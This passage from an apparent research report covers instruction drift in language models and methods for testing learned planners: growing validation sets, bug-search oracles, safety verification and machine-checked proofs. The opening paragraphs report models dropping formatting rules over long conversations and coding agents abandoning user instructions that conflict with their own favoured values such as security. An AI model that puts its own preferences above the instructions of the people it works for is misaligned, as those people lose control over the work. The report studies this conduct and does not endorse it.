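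Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It included the required incident number every time. Two of the other three models with detailed results showed a similar difference between prohibitions and requirements, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. Across all the models, failures increased with the amount of text, but the number of turns made no clear difference. Repeating the rules early enough restored compliance.

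Each report either keeps the rule or breaks it, so Hägele and colleagues' formula for passed tests applies, and variance's share of the error equals the compliance rate. This share falls from 73% to 33% as the conversation grows, so the failures become more consistent. The model is more likely returning to its usual way of writing reports as the prohibition loses influence than acquiring a goal of using bullet points. Gamage notes that nobody has tested whether important security rules fade at the same rate as these formatting rules.

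The evidence for stable goals is stronger when the assigned rule conflicts with something the model already favours. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports on three models that wrote code under instructions that conflicted with values such as security or privacy. The models readily abandoned instructions that went against these values but resisted pressure to abandon the values, and random mistakes would not consistently favour one side in this way. Violations tended to become more common over time, particularly when comments in the code argued for the favoured value.

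In the trading experiments, by contrast, agents drifted towards profits when told to cut emissions and towards lower emissions when told to maximize profits. A single hidden preference can't explain drift in both directions. Copying earlier behaviour and giving in to pressure explain it better, and a longer task gives agents more opportunity to do either.

Even the coding agents' behaviour shows a wrong goal only from the point of view of the person who wrote the instructions, who didn't get what they asked for. The model's developer may well have wanted the model to protect private data.

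## How can a wrong rule or goal be found before a planner is used?

Researchers found most of the wrong rules and goals in earlier sections by changing something besides size, such as adding loops to a maze or moving the cheese. Someone who wants to use a learned planner has to find such mistakes in advance, without knowing which change will expose them. The usual test is to run the planner on a fixed set of problems and measure its coverage, the share it solves.

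### What average coverage leaves out

A policy can score well at one problem size by luck. If it solves only 74% of the problems of that size, it still has a 5% chance of solving ten out of ten. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, point out that competition test sets have large gaps between sizes, and that the share of problems solved at each size is mostly 0 or 100%. When they tested a Blocksworld policy on many problems of every size, that share declined steadily as size increased, which the competition problems had not shown.

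Success on small problems is also a poor guide to which policy will do well on larger ones. *On Picking Good Policies* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing among 240 saved versions of action schema networks (ASNets), a design that can reuse its weights on any number of objects. In the Spanner domain, one method chose a version that had solved every training problem for 20 rounds in a row, or the last version if none had. The chosen version solved 6 of 84 test problems on average. The version that solved the most problems in a separate set, which included larger problems, solved about 82.

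### Validation problems that grow with the policy

Developers usually save a network after each round of training, test each version on slightly larger *validation* problems and keep the best. A fixed validation set can't separate two versions that both solve all of it. Gros and colleagues therefore generate validation problems as they go:

1. Start one object above the largest training size and generate ten random problems.
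2. Run the policy on them, with a limit on the number of steps.
3. If it solves at least 30%, add an object and repeat. Otherwise, stop.
4. Add up the coverage at all the sizes tried.

A policy that solves 100%, 80%, 50% and then 20% of the problems gets a score of 2.5.

They tested this on nine domains with graph networks that learned from optimal plans. The fixed validation set had 12 problems, which in most domains came from the three sizes just above the training range. They used this set in two ways, choosing either the policy whose predictions best matched the optimal plans or the one with the highest coverage. All three methods chose from the same training runs. The table shows the largest number of objects each chosen policy could handle before its coverage fell below 30% at two sizes in a row.

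| Domain | Largest training size | Fixed set, best match | Fixed set, coverage | Growing set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 14 | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Ferry | 15 | 107 | 57 | 148 |
| Satellite | 15 | 25 | 27 | 32 |
| Transport | 15 | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| Childsnack | 15 | 67 | 54 | 95 |
| Rovers | 17 | 15 | 27 | 32 |
| Gripper | 15 | 40 | 27 | 74 |
| Visitall | 49 | 64 | 196 | 484 |
| Logistics | 15 | 13 | 15 | 29 |

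The growing set gave the best policy in every domain, though in Blocksworld the gain over the better fixed method was small. The Ferry figure is probably too low, because that test ended at 150 objects while coverage was still stable. Validation on the growing set took about eight times as long as measuring coverage on the fixed set, but it is needed only during training.

The growing set also contains more problems than the fixed one, so some of the gain may come from the number of problems rather than their size. A fixed set with the same number of problems would separate the two effects.

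### How many test problems are enough?

For the final test, Gros and colleagues keep generating problems at each size until they have 90% confidence that the measured coverage is within five percentage points of the true value. If the true coverage is p, the number of problems m needed for a margin ε is roughly

m = 1.645² · p(1 − p) / ε²,

where 1.645 is the standard factor for 90% confidence. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, this gives 2.706 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 174 problems.

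| True coverage | Problems needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 271 |
| 80% | 174 |
| 95% | 52 |

With ten problems, the margin at 50% coverage is 26 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many problems. The formula gives a very small number of problems when coverage is close to 100%, and the estimated margin is zero if every run so far has succeeded. A tester should therefore also set a minimum number of problems.

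A narrow margin doesn't rule out rare failures. If a policy solves every problem except those of one kind, which make up 1% of the total, its coverage is 99%, and a tester needs 299 random problems for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If the generator never produces that kind of problem, testing more of its problems won't reveal the failure.

Müller and colleagues address this in a 2026 workshop proposal for a more general evaluation framework. The tester specifies in first-order logic which problems to generate, for example those where every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. A language model then edits the domain's existing problem generator to produce only such problems. A theorem prover checks samples of the generated problems and returns any errors to the language model, for up to ten rounds. In three trial domains, this took one to three rounds and 6 to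 21 minutes.

One trial in the Transport domain varied the number of objects while keeping the task easy. Each problem had a single package, a truck already beside it and a destination at most two roads away. Any other trucks and locations were irrelevant. A graph network, a program written by a language model and the traditional planner LAMA all solved every problem, with up to 100 objects.

The Satellite trial, which exposed the program that failed when an instrument was already on, also showed a weakness of the framework. The edited generator met the stated condition, but it added a suitable satellite for every image, which made the problems much easier than necessary. The theorem prover can reject a problem that breaks the condition, but it can't detect that the generator leaves out most of the problems that meet the condition.

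### A policy's mistake or an unsolvable problem?

Another approach searches for states that a policy handles badly. Failing to reach the goal doesn't always show a fault in the policy, because some states have no solution. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a *bug* as a state from which some other policy would do better. The policy's regret there, the gap between its result and the best possible one, is above zero. The result can be the cost of the plan, or a score of one if the policy reaches the goal and zero if it doesn't. It need not be the quantity that the policy learned to optimize.

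Their program takes a problem the policy can solve and makes short random walks from its starting state to collect up to 200 test states. It can favour actions that lead to states where the policy needs many steps. A *test oracle* then tries to confirm that a state is a bug. Finding the best possible result is as hard as optimal planning, so the oracles use cheaper checks that miss some bugs:

- The lookahead oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions and then runs the policy. If the policy does better after one of these detours, the original state is a bug.
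- The plan-improvement oracle gives the policy's plan to a program called Aras, which looks for a cheaper one.
- In domains where the planner can undo every action, every test state is solvable because the planner can return to the start. Any failure to reach the goal is therefore a bug.

Steinmetz and colleagues tested ASNets in ten domains. In Spanner, the policy solved all 40 benchmark problems but failed from about 140 of the 143 test states per problem. These failures were not bugs, since no plan existed from any of those states, presumably because the random walks had already taken the agent past spanners it needed. In Scanalyzer, the policy solved all 50 benchmark problems but failed from 4% of the states reached by ordinary random walks, and from 28.5% when the walks favoured difficult states. All of these states were solvable, so the failures were bugs that the benchmark problems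 had not revealed. A meaningful search for bugs took hours, partly because ASNets are slow to run.

Later oracles need less search. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) compares pairs of states. For states s and t, its program calculates a number D such that the lowest plan cost from t is at least D below the lowest plan cost from s. If the cost of the policy's plan from t is not at least D below that of its plan from s, the policy has a bug at t.

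For example, the stop-at-four policy halts once four loose blocks lie on the table. Suppose one block lies on x, and four other blocks form a separate tower. The policy clears x in two actions. If those four blocks lie loose on the table instead, clearing x would still take two actions, so D is zero, but the policy halts at once. The second state is therefore a bug, and a six-block problem is enough to find it.

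In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) compare a policy with versions of itself from earlier in training. If an earlier version does better from some state, the policy has a bug in that state. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) instead uses a search-based planner, which ignores the agent's reward, to check whether a task has a solution.

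Most bugs are not wrong goals. If the test measures cost, even one wasted step counts as a bug. The bug rate can still distinguish policies with similar coverage. Eisenhut and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of choosing a policy for the lift domain Miconic. Policies chosen the first way solved an average of 66 of 70 test problems, and those chosen the second way solved all 70. On problems that both could solve, the first group had bugs in 67% of the test states and the second in 48%.

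### Proofs for one size and for every size

Testing can find mistakes but can't show that there are none. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) presents a way to prove that a policy never reaches an unsafe state, such as one with too many blocks on the table. A program groups the states by simple facts about them. It links one group to another if the action the policy chooses in at least one state of the first group can lead to a state in the second. If no chain of links runs from the starting states to the unsafe ones, the policy is safe. If one does, the program checks whether the policy can actually follow it. If it can't, the program divides the groups more finely and tries again.

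An earlier version, from *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022), needed a person to choose these facts. The 2023 version finds them automatically. The table shows how long it took to prove policies safe in one set of Blocksworld tests, where each network had two hidden layers.

| Blocks | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
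|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 seconds | 13 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 6 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 99 minutes |
| 8 | 8 hours | no result in 12 hours | no result in 12 hours |

General-purpose verification tools couldn't prove any of the policies safe within the same time limit.

Each proof covers every starting state that meets a given condition, but only for one number of blocks. The networks were feed-forward with a fixed number of inputs, so a policy for six blocks can't run on eight. Vinzent and colleagues leave graph networks to future work. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to calculate bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

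For some symbolic planners, a proof can cover every size. Abdulaziz, Pommerening and Corrêa (2022), in *Mechanically Proving Guarantees of Generalized Heuristics*, studied a formula for Miconic:

h = 5a + 4b + 3c + 2d + e.

Here a is the number of passengers waiting on floors other than the lift's, b the number waiting on the lift's floor, c the number riding who have not reached their floor, d the number riding who have reached theirs, and e the number delivered. They proved that in every unsolved state, some action moves at least one passenger to a later stage and none to an earlier one, which lowers h by at least one. With n passengers, h starts at no more than 5n and ends at n, so a planner that always moves to the state with the lowest h needs at most 4n actions, however tall the building is.

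They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every step. Isabelle filled in many details automatically, such as showing that no passenger is in two stages at once, but a person had to choose the action for each case. The proof also relies on ten simple facts that the researchers had not yet proved, such as that a passenger always remains a passenger. The main drawback is the human work required, as one of the general theorems behind the proof takes about 500 lines to prove.

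The method works only for formulas that count objects in separate stages, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. Its guarantee also depends on assumptions about the domain, such as that there is only one lift and that each passenger has one destination.

### What each method would find

A correct proof can leave a fault undetected if the statement it proves doesn't rule that fault out. For example, the dismantle-all policy, which takes every tower apart, clears x at every size. A proof that it always clears x would be correct but would not reveal the unwanted work. The table compares how the methods would treat the two faulty tower policies.

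| Method | What it covers | Stop-at-four | Dismantle-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at each size | any policy, on average at the sizes tested | found if some towers are tall enough | missed |
| Bug search for failures to reach the goal | any policy, in the states tested | found if a test state makes it halt early | missed |
| Bug search for costly plans | any policy, in the states tested | found in the same states | found if it clears x late, but looks like ordinary waste |
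| Safety verification | small feed-forward networks, all permitted starts at one size | missed, because halting is safe | found if moving other towers counts as unsafe |
| Machine-checked proof | certain symbolic planners, all sizes | the proof fails | missed unless the statement protects other towers |

Coverage is the most direct measure of success on larger problems, but bug search and verification are better at finding particular violations. Any of these methods can miss a wrong goal if nobody has written down how it differs from the intended one.

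### Varying size and structure separately

Suppose every problem in a test set starts with all the passengers waiting for an elevator on the ground floor. A planner has learned to pick everyone up there, then go up and stop at each destination. It would solve all 271 problems at every size from 5 to 500 floors, but it would fail in a three-floor building if one passenger were waiting on the second floor.

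To catch such a rule, a tester can list the ways real problems may differ from the training problems and vary each one while keeping the size fixed. The tester should also score each run against both the intended goal and a suspected proxy goal, and let the run continue until the policy stops. Tests usually end a run as soon as the stated goal is met, which could hide what dismantle-all does next.

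In the tower example, suppose the intended goal is to clear x and leave the other towers untouched, while the proxy goal is to leave no tower standing. The table shows which goals each policy achieves.

| Problem | Clear-x | Stop-at-four | Dismantle-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 blocks: four above x | both | both | both |
| 5 blocks: one above x, and a tower of three | intended only | intended only | proxy only |
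| 13 blocks: twelve above x | both | neither | both |
| 13 blocks: four above x, and two towers of four | intended only | intended only | proxy only |

The first and third rows differ only in size, so comparing them exposes stop-at-four. Dismantle-all can be exposed without adding blocks, by comparing the first and second rows, which differ only in structure. The fourth row tests for policies that fail only when a problem is both larger and differently arranged.

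A policy that achieves neither goal may have lost its ability or may be following a wrong rule, so the tester still has to look at the failed runs.

In a real domain, each row would represent a family of random problems. At 90% confidence per family, estimating the results for four families to within five percentage points each takes at most 1,084 runs. The chance that all four estimates fall within that margin is about 66%, so a tester who needs all of them to be right would need a higher confidence level for each family.

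A double score can only test for a proxy goal that someone has thought of. Researchers can look for candidates with methods from earlier sections, such as comparing a network's wrong answers with those of a known algorithm, reading the network's plans from its activations, or examining the problems that regret-based training selects.
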